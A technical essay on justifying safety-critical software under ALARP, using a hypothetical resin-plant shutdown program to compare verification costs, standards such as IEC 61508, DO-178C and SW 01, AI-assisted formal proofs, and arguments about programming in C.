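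Hardware engineers have a milder form of the problem. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), guidance for the process industries, warns that engineers may spend a long time designing an alternative only to find that its cost is grossly disproportionate. It also raises the questions of who has to propose a precaution and what happens if nobody can think of one. The association recommends considering ALARP throughout a project instead of confirming at the end that no easy improvements remain. This is good advice for software, because early decisions determine how much work the search will take. For example, a computer can exhaustively check the resin plant's program while the program uses only two temperature readings, but not once the developers add a year of stored readings.

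The burden of searching also counts in law, because the sacrifice in Edwards includes time and trouble as well as money. A company may therefore stop searching when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to what it is likely to find, but it is hard to recognise when that point has come.

Malekzadeh and Bate (2014), in *Making an ALARP Decision of Sufficient Testing*, propose a rule for when to stop testing for a program's longest response time. Engineers run the program on many inputs and record the slowest response, which gradually rises as testing continues. Malekzadeh and Bate's algorithm monitors whether this maximum is converging and signals the tester to stop when any significant increase would need a disproportionate amount of further testing. They present this as a quantified ALARP judgement, which earlier work had not provided.

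Suppose the resin plant's program has to close the valves within two seconds. In the first 1,000 test runs, the slowest response takes 1.40 seconds. The slowest time rises to 1.52 seconds after 10,000 runs, 1.55 after 100,000 and 1.56 after a million. Finding a response another hundredth of a second slower might take ten million runs, so the tester stops.

The longest response time seen in testing can level off well below the true maximum. Suppose the program takes three seconds when its alarm log is full, and the testers start every run with an empty log. They could run it for a year without seeing the delay, even though the log in the real plant fills up every winter. A slow path that is equally rare in tests and in service matters much less, because a delay on one demand in ten million hardly affects whether the program meets a target of one failure in 1,000. The rule's reliability therefore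 depends on how closely the test conditions match those in the plant.

The algorithm also compares extra milliseconds with extra testing time, whereas ALARP compares harm with cost. A tenth of a second makes no difference if the program has half a second to spare, but may matter a great deal if it has less. To convert milliseconds into harm, the company still needs an estimate of what a late response would do.

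AI has started to change the balance between searching for flaws and repairing them. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that one model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck. Repairing safety-critical software has always taken more work than editing the code, because each repair means repeating the tests, which take 32 days at the resin plant.

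### Why ALARP does not add up across parts

The difficulties so far concern a single precaution against a single hazard. A real plant has many of each, and its safety case usually deals with them one at a time. In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013) examined real safety cases from several industries and found that their writers commonly claim the risk of the whole system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP, typically without justifying that step. The paper describes several situations in which the step fails.

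One difficulty is that precautions can share a cost. Their example is a static analysis tool, which searches code for faults without running it. Suppose the resin company has four vessels, each with its own shutdown program. The tool costs £60,000 and would remove £2,000 worth of risk from each vessel. In each vessel's own safety case, the cost is 30 times the benefit, so the company can refuse the tool. For the site as a whole, the cost is 7.5 times the benefit, and the company has to buy it.

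Precautions can also interfere with each other. On a submarine, a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning. At the resin plant, a larger flow of coolant stops a runaway sooner but could push hot resin out of the vessel onto the people nearby. Engineers who considered only the risk of the vessel bursting would choose too large a flow.

Several precautions may also rely on the same limited resource, such as an operator's attention, so safety cases that are each sound alone may not be sound together. Each of the four safety cases might assume that the operator will open a coolant valve by hand within five minutes of an alarm. If one pump cools all four vessels and it breaks down, the operator has to reach four valves in those five minutes.

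Menon and colleagues therefore define ALARP for the whole system. Let Mp be one complete set of choices about how to design, build and operate it, with total cost Cp and total risk R. Let Mq be an alternative set, with cost Cq and risk R′. Then Mp is ALARP if no alternative has a lower risk (R′ < R) and also satisfies one of these conditions:

Cq < Cp, or (R − R′) / (Cp − Cq) < F

Under the first condition, an alternative that is both safer and cheaper rules out Mp immediately. The second condition deals with alternatives that are safer but cost more. The numerator of the fraction is the risk the alternative would remove. The denominator is the extra cost with a minus sign, because Cq is larger than Cp. The fraction is therefore negative, and its size is the risk removed per extra pound.

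F is a negative constant that sets the limit. If the alternative removes more risk per pound than the size of F, the company cannot keep Mp. Menon and colleagues call F the disproportionality factor, but it is the negative reciprocal of the usual factor. If the company expresses risk in pounds, a usual disproportion factor of 10 corresponds to F = −0.1.

For the verification, Mp is the plant with the unverified program and Mq is the plant with the verified one. At the assumed rate, the fraction is £4,642 divided by −£200,000, or −0.023. This is not below −0.1, so the unverified plant passes. If the true rate is ten times higher, the fraction is −0.23 and the unverified plant fails.

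R is the risk of the whole system, so if the analysts calculate it correctly, the formula accounts for a shared tool or an overloaded operator. They may add up the individual risks only if those risks are independent. Menon and colleagues present the formula as an informal aid to thinking, and it has gaps. For example, it does not cover an alternative that is safer at exactly the same cost, though changing the first condition to "no more than Cp" would fix that.

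A more serious gap is that a design can meet the formula's threshold even though HSE would reject it. In the earlier choice between an extra alarm and a second shutdown system, HSE's method required the second system. Under the formula, the alarm alone is already ALARP, because the fraction for moving from the alarm to the second system is −0.046, which is not below −0.1. A company could use the formula to justify the cheaper option.

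The comparison also covers only the alternatives that somebody has proposed. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the list might contain no ALARP design. If nobody at the resin company suggests checking the filter, the formula cannot show that this option is missing.

Splitting the work between suppliers makes ALARP even harder to justify. Buyers of complex military systems often require each supplier to justify a separate ALARP claim. In an example from Menon and colleagues, more realistic training is more dangerous for the trainees but makes them safer in combat. Two suppliers working in isolation cannot balance these risks, and each may increase the other's risk without knowing it.

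The resin plant's filter could easily have arisen this way. A software firm discards sudden temperature jumps because faulty sensors produce them, and regards its own risk as ALARP. The firm that designed the chemical process knows that violent runaway reactions produce real jumps, but never sees the code. Only the resin company deals with both firms, so it has to assess the combined risk itself.

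### Lower risk or more confidence

Menon and colleagues also distinguish reducing a risk from becoming more confident about its size. Much of safety engineering only increases confidence. This may still be worth paying for, because a better estimate can show that an expensive precaution is unnecessary, or that the company needs one it had dismissed. They suggest a company might reasonably weigh the two kinds of spending against each other.

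To do so, the company has to know which estimate of the risk to use, and Menon and colleagues found no consensus on whether it should be the expected risk or the worst case. This choice determines the outcome in the verification example, where a 10% chance of a tenfold higher rate gives a ratio of 23 using the expected risk and 4.3 using the worst case.

Johnson and colleagues describe a window of uncertainty around a risk estimate, whose width depends on factors such as the analysts' competence and the limits of their tools. Safety engineers focus on the upper end of the window, and regulators often require an argument about confidence alongside the argument about risk. This favours a pessimistic estimate. But for a program that nobody has tested, the worst case is that it fails every time. The plant would then explode once a century, and halving that risk would be worth about £4.6 million,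 so the company would have to buy almost any available verification. A company that uses the worst case therefore has to state how unlikely a case must be before it ignores it, and why.

A company can sometimes make its uncertainty about a program's failure rate much less important by first lowering the risk in another way. Suppose a simple thermostat costs £30,000 and would stop 90% of the explosions that the program fails to prevent. At the assumed failure rate, the thermostat's benefit is £8,355 and the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.6, so the company has to install it in any case. Verifying the program would then be worth only £464, and the ratio for verification rises from 43 to 431. Even if the program is ten times worse than assumed, that ratio is 43 and the company may refuse to verify it.

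That favours spending on a simple, independent back-up before spending on more confidence in the software. The company would still have to check that the thermostat is independent, but that is much easier than verifying a program. When a back-up is impossible, as for some functions of an airliner's flight controls, the developers have little choice but to pay for more confidence.

### Cheaper proofs and a stricter duty

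The £200,000 price was typical when formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software on generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

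Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications and then wrote the proofs, according to the Ukrainian news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (РБК-Украина). The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library. They apply to the compiled instructions that the processor executes, so they don't rely on the compiler having translated the code correctly. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary tests had not reached in years.

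The proof checker limits the risk of using an AI to write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified.

Other projects report similar savings. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six very difficult statements. Theorem estimates that the task would have taken months to years by hand. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, work that had previously taken three specialists five months. Developers of the technology produced these results, and a textbook or a well-studied protocol has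 a clearer specification than most industrial software.

For the resin plant, a fall in price changes the duty even if nobody learns anything new about the program. If the same verification costs £20,000, the ratio at the assumed rate drops from 43 to 4.3, and the company has to buy it. The duty changes at a price of about £46,000. The company would therefore have to reconsider a refusal that was lawful when the plant opened, just as it would if a sensor had become cheaper.

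The lower price also weakens the objection that nobody can know the benefit beforehand. When verification cost £200,000, the company had to decide whether the program's pfd was nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. It no longer needs to decide this first, because at £20,000 it has to verify the program in either case.

But the £20,000 has to buy a proof that rules out the failure behind the risk. Anthropic's proofs show that test programs built from the libraries cannot crash in certain ways, for inputs up to a set size. They apply only to single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, under the assumptions stated in each proof. The resin plant's filter discards a true reading without crashing, so a proof of this kind would not rule out that failure. If crashes account for only 5% of the explosion risk, ruling them out is worth £464. At £20,000, the ratio of cost to benefit is then 43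 again, and the company can refuse to pay for the proof.

The company needs a proof that the valves close whenever the true temperature passes 150 °C. Someone has to write that requirement in mathematical form, along with a model of how the sensors behave. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that verification in general requires people to first specify how an application should behave. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification firm, think that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. If an AI writes the specification as well, it might copy the filter rule from the code and prove that the program obeys it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in *Inc. Russia* that automated specifications can create a false sense of security.

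Faults can also occur in whatever a verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the program relied on. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said in Inc. Russia that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its own tests still found faults afterwards. Wilson sells tests, but the two accounts agree, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), which is optimistic about the method, also stresses that verified systems can have bugs.

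The resin company should therefore include in its £20,000 the time its engineers spend writing the specification, comparing it with the chemistry and testing the finished system. Those costs may fall much more slowly than the cost of the proof. If they come to £50,000, the company can again refuse at the assumed rate, however little the proof itself costs.

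## Development activities and assurance evidence in standards

If a company cannot predict what a search for faults will find, it can follow a published standard, which lists the work that other engineers have agreed is enough. The resin company would probably use IEC 61508, which applies to most industries, while aircraft developers use DO-178C. Under both, engineers assign a level based on how dangerous a failure would be, and the level determines how they must develop and check the software.

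### From a hazard to a list of methods

Under IEC 61508, the level belongs to a safety function, such as closing the valves when the reactor overheats. Suppose the resin plant's cooling fails once in ten years, and the company wants the vessel to burst no more than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown function has to reduce the risk a thousandfold, so it may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The company looks up that figure in the table of safety integrity levels (SILs):

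| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, and the right-hand column is for those it needs more often or all the time. The figures in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. For example, a function that has one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten will fail about once in 88,000 hours.

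A target on the boundary between two levels belongs to the lower one, so the resin plant's target is at the strict end of SIL 2. If a separate thermostat first cut the risk tenfold, the program would need only SIL 1. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), a component that performs several functions must meet the highest of their levels unless the engineers separate the functions well enough. If the company added a monthly production report to the shutdown program without separating the two, it would have to write the report to SIL 2 as well.

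Each level covers a tenfold range. With the faulty filter, the program misses 1 runaway in 200, which is five times worse than the company's target but still within SIL 2. The company therefore has to state its target as a number as well as a level.

To judge the design, engineers then calculate how often the hardware will fail dangerously, check that it has enough redundancy, and rate the "systematic capability" of each device, which is a grade for the care taken to avoid design mistakes. They cannot claim a higher SIL for the function than the lowest of these grades. They judge software mainly by its systematic capability. The standard has tables of techniques for each stage of development, and it recommends more of them, and more strongly, as the SIL rises. Engineers calculate the failure rate in the SIL table for a valve, but for a program they treat it as a target that determines which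 techniques they should use.

DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. It sets objectives and leaves developers some choice of method. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B 69 and Level D 26. DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator, says the objectives range from planning and requirements to verification and liaison with the certifying authority. Higher levels also require independent checks on more of the work.

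Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code, is required only at Level A. Suppose the resin plant's program also reacts to high pressure and has a maintenance mode for technicians. It shuts the reactor down if either the temperature or the pressure is too high and the program is not in maintenance mode.

| Test | Too hot | Pressure too high | Maintenance mode | Correct response |
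|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Shut down |
| 2 | No | No | No | Carry on |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Carry on |

At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, and test 1 is enough to run the shutdown command. At Level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 2. For MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in temperature, tests 2 and 3 only in pressure, and tests 1 and 4 only in mode, so all four are needed.

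If the programmer had entered the pressure limit in the wrong units, so that no real pressure could exceed it, tests 1 and 2 would pass and test 3 would expose the mistake. A decision with ten conditions needs about 11 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024. MC/DC testing is still expensive across a whole aircraft. Thomas accepts that it may find errors that other tests miss, but doubts that it is a good use of the money.

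### A fact about the project and a claim about the product

The safety case has to support the claim that this program, in this plant, seldom fails to stop a runaway. Evidence that the project followed a method does not directly show how often the program fails.

The filter in the resin plant's program shows the gap between the two. It contains one decision, whether a reading is more than 20 degrees above the last one. Two tests satisfy MC/DC: a jump of 25 degrees, which the program discards as specified, and a jump of 5 degrees, which it accepts. The company could truthfully report full coverage by aviation's most demanding measure, even though the program would miss every violent runaway.

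*Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a similar gap in the justification for a simple nuclear control system that has to guarantee some condition in the plant. The part that cites standards would list suitable specification methods, an independent check and topics such as response times, but it would typically not mention that condition.

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, warned that developing software to a given level did not assign it a failure rate, and that safety assessors could not use the level as they would use a hardware failure rate. IEC 61508, by contrast, ties both techniques and failure rates to the same SIL, so a reader can easily assume that using the techniques achieves the rate. Habli and colleagues quote the safety consultant Felix Redmill, who objected in 2000 that the choice of techniques for each SIL rests on value judgements,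 and that even careful use of the techniques does not necessarily achieve the SIL.

Habli and colleagues call this a large inductive gap, meaning that the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. They propose to bridge it with an explicit argument about the product. Their example is an air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely, with a required failure probability of 2 in 100 million. The designers use two interlock components of different design, which directly lowers the expected failure rate, provided the two do not fail together. Each component can then be less reliable than the target for the pair.

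The argument changes when it reaches a single component. Engineers test the component and analyse a mathematical model of its states, which increases their confidence in it but not its reliability. According to Habli and colleagues, the engineers must then show that their confidence is high enough for the reliability required.

Facts about the project appear lower in the argument, as reasons to trust each item of evidence. For the missile tests, these include whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether the tests covered every safety requirement, and whether they ran on the final code and the real hardware. A careful process therefore supports the claim that the test results are sound, and those results support the claim about the missile.

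This only partly closes the gap. Habli and colleagues admit that when there are two interlock components, it is hard to say precisely how reliable each must be, and they rely on judgement to match confidence to reliability. The advantage is that a reviewer can see exactly where judgement is used and challenge it. For a modest target such as the resin plant's, the company can do better by testing the failure rate directly.

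In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly propose judging whether evidence is sufficient by how well it can address a specific, explicit claim, which they consider the only way to decide. Suppose the resin company has a coverage report, a log of response times and a set of simulated violent runaways. For the claim that the valves close within two seconds, the log is direct evidence, and the coverage report helps by showing that the timed runs exercised the whole program. For the claim that the program acts on every true reading above 150 °C, the simulations are direct evidence, but the log and the report are nearly worthless because both assume that the filter rule is right.

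Habli and colleagues distinguish how sure the reviewer is of the evidence from how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A log of 10,000 slow runaways may be accurate and still give little reason to think the program can stop a violent one.

### Three kinds of separation

People who complain that a standard separates development from assurance may mean that it lists activities without explaining what each one shows, that the evidence comes after the design is fixed, or that someone other than the developers produces the evidence. Each of these affects a safety case differently.

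Activities that a standard leaves unexplained do the most harm. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends "formal methods" for the most critical software, although the term covers hundreds of techniques. He imagines a summer intern who uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements, and submits the result for a university class. The company has then used formal methods, but the intern may have misread the requirements, or the product's design may differ from the one she checked.

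Ladkin lists 26 specific uses of formal methods, so that an assessor can ask which of them the developers completed. He also proposes that the standard should require results:

- The safety requirements are unambiguous and consistent, and rule out every dangerous behaviour that their own vocabulary can express.
- The design fulfils the requirements.
- The source code fulfils the design.
- The instructions on the processor fulfil the source code.
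- Errors that arise while the program runs, such as dividing by zero, do not contribute to a dangerous failure.

The requirement about vocabulary would probably have exposed the fault in the resin plant's filter, because once the specification mentions sudden jumps in temperature, someone has to decide what the program should do when a jump is real. The other four requirements would only have ensured that the processor carried out the faulty rule exactly. Ladkin has no complete proposal for testing, because he thinks nobody has stated precisely what kind of assurance comes from routine tests.

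The company also cannot make an ALARP judgement from a list of activities that doesn't state their purposes. To decide whether the cost of MC/DC is grossly disproportionate, the company needs to know which failures MC/DC makes less likely. Without that information, it cannot justify leaving the activity out and has no reason to do more than the list requires.

The list and the argument can still be in different documents. EUROCAE's *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (2009), for air traffic software, describes processes that generate evidence. Its scope excludes the safety arguments that use this evidence, which does no harm as long as somebody writes them.

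Collecting evidence late is harmful when nobody has thought about it earlier. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists after-the-fact assurance, confirmation bias and treating the safety case as paperwork as weaknesses of current practice. He proposes a process in which engineers look for ways the system may not be safe. A company that has finished its program and booked an opening date has strong reasons to explain away a bad result. It may also find that it cannot get the evidence at all, for instance because the program stores too much data for anyone to test exhaustively.

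Some evidence has to come late, because the company must run its final tests on the program it will install. For a good safety case, the company therefore plans the evidence before it fixes the design and collects part of it afterwards. The same problem affects proposals to base safety cases for AI on tests of a finished model.

Evidence from independent people usually strengthens a safety case. For example, a programmer who writes a filter in the belief that sudden jumps come from broken sensors will probably write tests that reflect this belief. The machinery standard IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021) includes requirements for independence in software verification and validation.

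Independent testers who work from the same specification would still approve the filter, so a chemist who knows how violent runaways behave would be a more useful reviewer than a second programmer. Independence helps only with checking, and the software firm and the process designers still need to share information while they build the system.

### Standards that start from evidence

Some standards specify what a developer must show but let the developer choose the methods. SW 01, a set of rules for air traffic software, is one example. The CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, published it in December 2002 as part of CAP 670. The rules are meant to reduce the risks of deploying software in a safety-related air traffic system to a tolerable level.

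SW 01 requires arguments and evidence for five claims: that the safety requirements are right, that the software satisfies them, that engineers can trace each requirement to the part of the design that satisfies it, that other software does not interfere, and that all the evidence comes from the same known version. Direct evidence, such as tests and analysis, supports these claims, and backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is trustworthy. Habli and colleagues proposed a similar structure eight years later. In 2017 Thomas knew of no other published standard for safety-critical software that took this approach.

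The CAA's *CAP 670* (2019) still included SW 01. The CAA's *AMC to CAP 670 SW 01* (2010), which gives guidance on applying the rules to bought-in equipment, was still current in June 2026.

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar approach. Issue 4 of its Defence Standard 00-56, from 2007, set a few high-level objectives and required a safety argument "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system". It applied to the whole system, including software, and called for numerical reliability targets for complex electronic parts. Later issues have replaced it.

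The Defence Standard also defined ALARP, whereas SW 01 aims for a tolerable level of risk. In the military definition, the cost of a precaution includes any loss of defence capability. MOD's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2007), a procedure now out of date, told project teams to show that they had actively and systematically looked for further ways to reduce risk. It also warned that good practice was unlikely to cover all the risks of most military systems, especially those that come from how a system functions. A software team therefore could not assume that following a standard was enough.

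The US National Academies reached similar conclusions in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which Thomas co-edited. The report makes three demands of anyone who claims that software is dependable:

- **Explicit claims.** The developer states which properties the system has, what they assume about its surroundings and how dependable each one is, preferably in numbers.
- **Evidence.** A "dependability case" argues from the software and those assumptions to the claimed properties. Testing alone is usually insufficient, so the case also needs analysis. Reviewing the case should cost no more than about a tenth of what it cost to write.
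- **Expertise.** Developers may choose their own methods, but they need to know best practice and depart from it only with good reason.

To meet the demand for explicit claims, the resin company would have to state both that its program shuts the reactor down reliably and that this assumes the true temperature never rises by more than 20 degrees between readings. A chemist could reject that assumption in minutes, without reading any code.

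The report still gives process evidence a role, for example in showing that the software in service is the same as the software the developers tested. It also acknowledges that producing the evidence will probably stretch the best current practice to its limit.

| Document | What the developer has to provide | Who chooses the methods |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Hardware failure rates, and techniques suited to the SIL | Mostly the standard |
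| DO-178C | Proof of meeting the objectives for the level | The developer, within the objectives |
| SW 01 | Arguments and evidence that the software's risk is tolerable | The developer |
| Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 4 | A safety argument that matches the risk | The developer |
| *Software for Dependable Systems* | Explicit claims, evidence and expertise | The developer, with reasons for departing from best practice |

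Regulators can combine the two types. In a proposed amendment, MAA (2015) reproduced requirements for British military aircraft. These accepted DO-178C as a way of assuring airborne software, provided that an auditable safety case under Defence Standard 00-56 supported it. Developers could use the civil standard to produce evidence but still had to explain what it showed about the aircraft.

### Good production and independent checks in nuclear assessment

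British nuclear inspectors look for two kinds of support for a computer-based safety system. The first is production excellence, which means that the supplier followed current standards at every stage, had a sound quality system and tested every function. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team separate from the supplier examines the finished software, for example by analysing the code and running statistical tests. If the inspectors find weaknesses in production, the licence holder has to take further measures to address them.

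A hypothetical example shows why development activities and assurance evidence are both useful. Suppose a program is either good, meeting the resin plant's target by failing once in 1,000 demands, or bad, failing once in 100. Careful development leaves a 10% chance of a bad program, and careless development leaves a 50% chance. An independent team then runs 300 simulated demands without a failure. A good program passes this test 74% of the time and a bad one 5%.

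| Production | Chance of a bad program before the test | Chance after 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 0.7% |
| Careless | 50% | 6.2% |

Careful production and the test together leave far less doubt about the program than either does alone. This result depends on the supplier and the testers not making the same mistake, such as forgetting violent runaways.

Bishop and colleagues explain that compliance also contributes to nuclear safety cases because standards often require design principles, such as keeping critical systems apart from less critical ones and ensuring that no single failure defeats the protection. These rules limit how far a failure can spread, which reduces the amount of equipment that needs a detailed argument, and they tend to keep designs simple. The operating system in Bishop and colleagues' example repeats the same steps in a fixed cycle, and nothing that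 happens in the plant alters its behaviour. A rule that led designers to such a system would make evidence about the product easier to obtain. Prescriptive rules about the design are therefore more directly connected with safety than rules about how the team should work.

### Whether higher levels give safer software

The 10% in the calculation above would have to come from a record of how often careful projects produce bad programs, and little such evidence exists. Thomas cites one evaluation of software developed to DO-178, which found no discernible difference in defects between Level A software and software at lower levels. Habli and colleagues cite a 2001 review by the York computer scientist John McDermid, who concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels bring lower failure rates, though he did not regard this assessment as conclusive.

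One possible reason for finding no difference is that Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, although it requires independent checks on more of them, so software at the two levels may be about equally good. The most critical functions may also be harder to program, which would hide the benefit of extra care. And a count of defects is a poor guide to failures, since one fault that causes a failure in every runaway is worse than fifty that never cause one. These findings are a good reason not to infer a failure rate from a level, but they do not show that the activities are useless.

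Thomas goes further and says there is no evidence that following all the practices for SIL 4 would reliably achieve even SIL 1. He is referring to software that runs continuously, for which even SIL 1 is too strict to demonstrate by testing. For shutdown systems, researchers could have several teams write the same program at each level and count the failures. In 4,600 simulated demands, even the best program within SIL 1 would fail about 46 times, while the worst within SIL 3 would fail about five times. The programs would be expensive to write, but the experiment would measure the value of the levels better than another comparison of defect counts.

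The best evidence for prescriptive standards comes from aviation, where over nearly 30 years investigators attributed no airliner loss to DO-178 software departing from its requirements. Habli and colleagues also mention operational data that suggest some avionics software fails less than once in 10 million hours. Other parts of the system, including redundant computers, trained pilots and thorough accident investigation, also contributed to this record, and we can't tell from it which of the 71 objectives matter. Even so, the record is a reason for caution about replacing prescriptive standards.

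Prescription also makes the work predictable. A supplier can estimate the cost of meeting a known list, and an assessor can check each project in much the same way. A sensor maker can have its product certified once and sell it to hundreds of plants, which would otherwise each have to build an argument about the sensor from scratch. The lists also preserve lessons that a new team might miss. Habli and colleagues, who want to move away from prescription, still value DO-178B as guidance on repeatable, high-quality engineering.

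Checking a safety argument takes more skill than confirming that a team met each objective, because assessors have to find bad reasoning and look for contrary evidence. Habli and colleagues would like to publish successful examples for assessors to learn from, but companies often keep these confidential, and developers might copy a published example as though it were the required answer. A regulator with few experts could therefore get more safety from a good checklist than from arguments it cannot assess. This is less true for new kinds of system, because a checklist can only contain lessons already learned.

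At the start of June 2026, the published edition of IEC 61508's software part was still the one from 2010. IEC registered the replacement's final text for formal approval on 1 June, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. IEC's planned changes to the general part deal with AI, levels of independence, and the difference between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a component has achieved.

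The draft software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a mandatory annex on selecting techniques. Another annex covers the properties that the techniques should give the software, but it is only informative. An assessor may therefore still have to ask the developer for an argument explaining what a technique has shown about a particular program.

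## Why justification lags behind engineering practice

Engineers sometimes cannot produce an ALARP argument even for tools they use every day. In October 2018 Thomas asked specialists on the System Safety mailing list whether anyone could share one for software written in C. Cleary (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, replied that such an argument takes context and thought, and suggested that Thomas write one. Over the next few days other members offered coding rules and accident statistics, which could be used as support for an ALARP argument but do not amount to one.

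### The trouble with C

Thomas was responding to an example from another member, Olwen Morgan, who had written a line of C that passes three values to a function, adding 1 to the same variable for each. With two compilers, Morgan's program gave the order of the three steps as first, second, third. With another, it gave third, third, third. The C standard does not define what such a line should do, so none of the compilers broke its rules, although Morgan blamed over-zealous optimisation.

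Suppose the resin plant's program uses a line like this to fetch three successive temperatures and check whether they are rising. Compiled one way, it might compare 140, 145 and 152 °C, but a different compiler might make it compare 152 °C with itself and find no rise. Changing compilers could therefore introduce this fault even if nobody edited the program.

In an ALARP argument, a company has to explain why it left out any further precaution that might be reasonably practicable. One possible precaution is to use a programming language whose rules give each program a single meaning, the kind of language Thomas wanted people to support. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, is designed to be such a language. A company that chooses C therefore needs a reason for rejecting SPARK.

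The reason could be cost. In HSE's example, eliminating the risk of an explosion was worth £9,283. If the ambiguities of C caused a tenth of that risk, a company using a disproportion factor of 10 would have to spend up to about £9,300 to avoid them. Using SPARK for a new program might add £5,000 in training, so the company would have to use it. Rewriting an existing C program might cost £100,000, so the company could refuse. An ALARP argument for C is therefore possible, at least for old code, but it depends on a guess about how much of the risk C's ambiguities cause.

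Andrew Banks replied to Thomas that coding rules such as MISRA and CERT eliminate some of the "stupidities" that C allows. A rule against changing a variable twice in one expression would prohibit Morgan's line. If the company enforces such rules with a checking tool, C poses less risk, so switching languages would remove less of it. This is probably the best start to an ALARP argument for C, though the company would still have to show which ambiguities the rules leave.

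### What a good service record can justify

Daniels, who later wrote the critique of software statistics with Tudor, answered Thomas by citing aviation's safety record in *A small taste of what we're up against* (2018). More than 25,000 certified jet airliners were in service, many with software written in C, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software fault. Daniels wrote this on 26 October, three days before the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed everyone on board.

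In the same discussion, Ladkin (2018) accepted the claim as far as public information went, but listed several occasions when an airliner could have been lost, including the Boeing 777 that used a broken accelerometer in 2005 and two incidents in 2008. An Airbus A330 had also crashed on a test flight in 1994, partly because the crew lost critical flight information when the nose was high. Ladkin added that people disagree about what a software fault is. Some engineers blame the software when it follows a specification that allows something dangerous, and others do not.

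Daniels then agreed that software had played a part in a number of incidents, 15 of which he had listed in 2011. Most came from unsafe requirements. In one of the 2008 incidents, a sensor unit on an A330 sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the flight control computer pitched the aircraft down because its algorithm could not handle them. Daniels did not know which programming language the developers had used for the sensor unit, the flight control computer or the unit in the 777, so the incident record is weak evidence about C.

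Thomas called avionics a very special case. An aircraft manufacturer may not survive a series of crashes, investigators examine every one in detail, and designers invest heavily in making the aircraft tolerate the failure of individual parts. A maker of factory equipment could use the same language without any of these protections.

Tudor (2018), also in that discussion, was sitting in an aircraft about to start its engines when he asked whether Daniels's example was ALARP. The record alone is not enough to answer his question, because it does not include the cost of a further precaution, but it does limit how much such a precaution could be worth.

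That limit may still be high. Suppose a software failure would kill 200 people, a loss of about £453 million at HSE's current value. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies 90 million hours without such a failure supports a failure rate of about 1 in 20 million hours. At that rate, the next 90 million hours would bring four or five crashes, and preventing them would be worth about £2 billion. If the software met the target of 1 failure in a billion hours, prevention would still be worth about £41 million, because a single improved program serves the whole fleet. In this example, a perfect record is not enough to rule out a safer language as too expensive.

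A program's operating record comes too late to justify its first flight, but the record can help a company decide whether to keep the program unchanged, since a rewrite could introduce new faults.

### Why the argument comes after the product

For the most demanding targets, strong evidence comes only with use. According to Daniels, the spikes on the A330 occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, so a tester without a reason to simulate them would have been very unlikely to see one. This does not excuse the resin company, because 32 days is enough to test its shutdown system against the target of one failure in 1,000 demands. Delay in getting evidence therefore explains late justification much better for flight controls than for a shutdown system.

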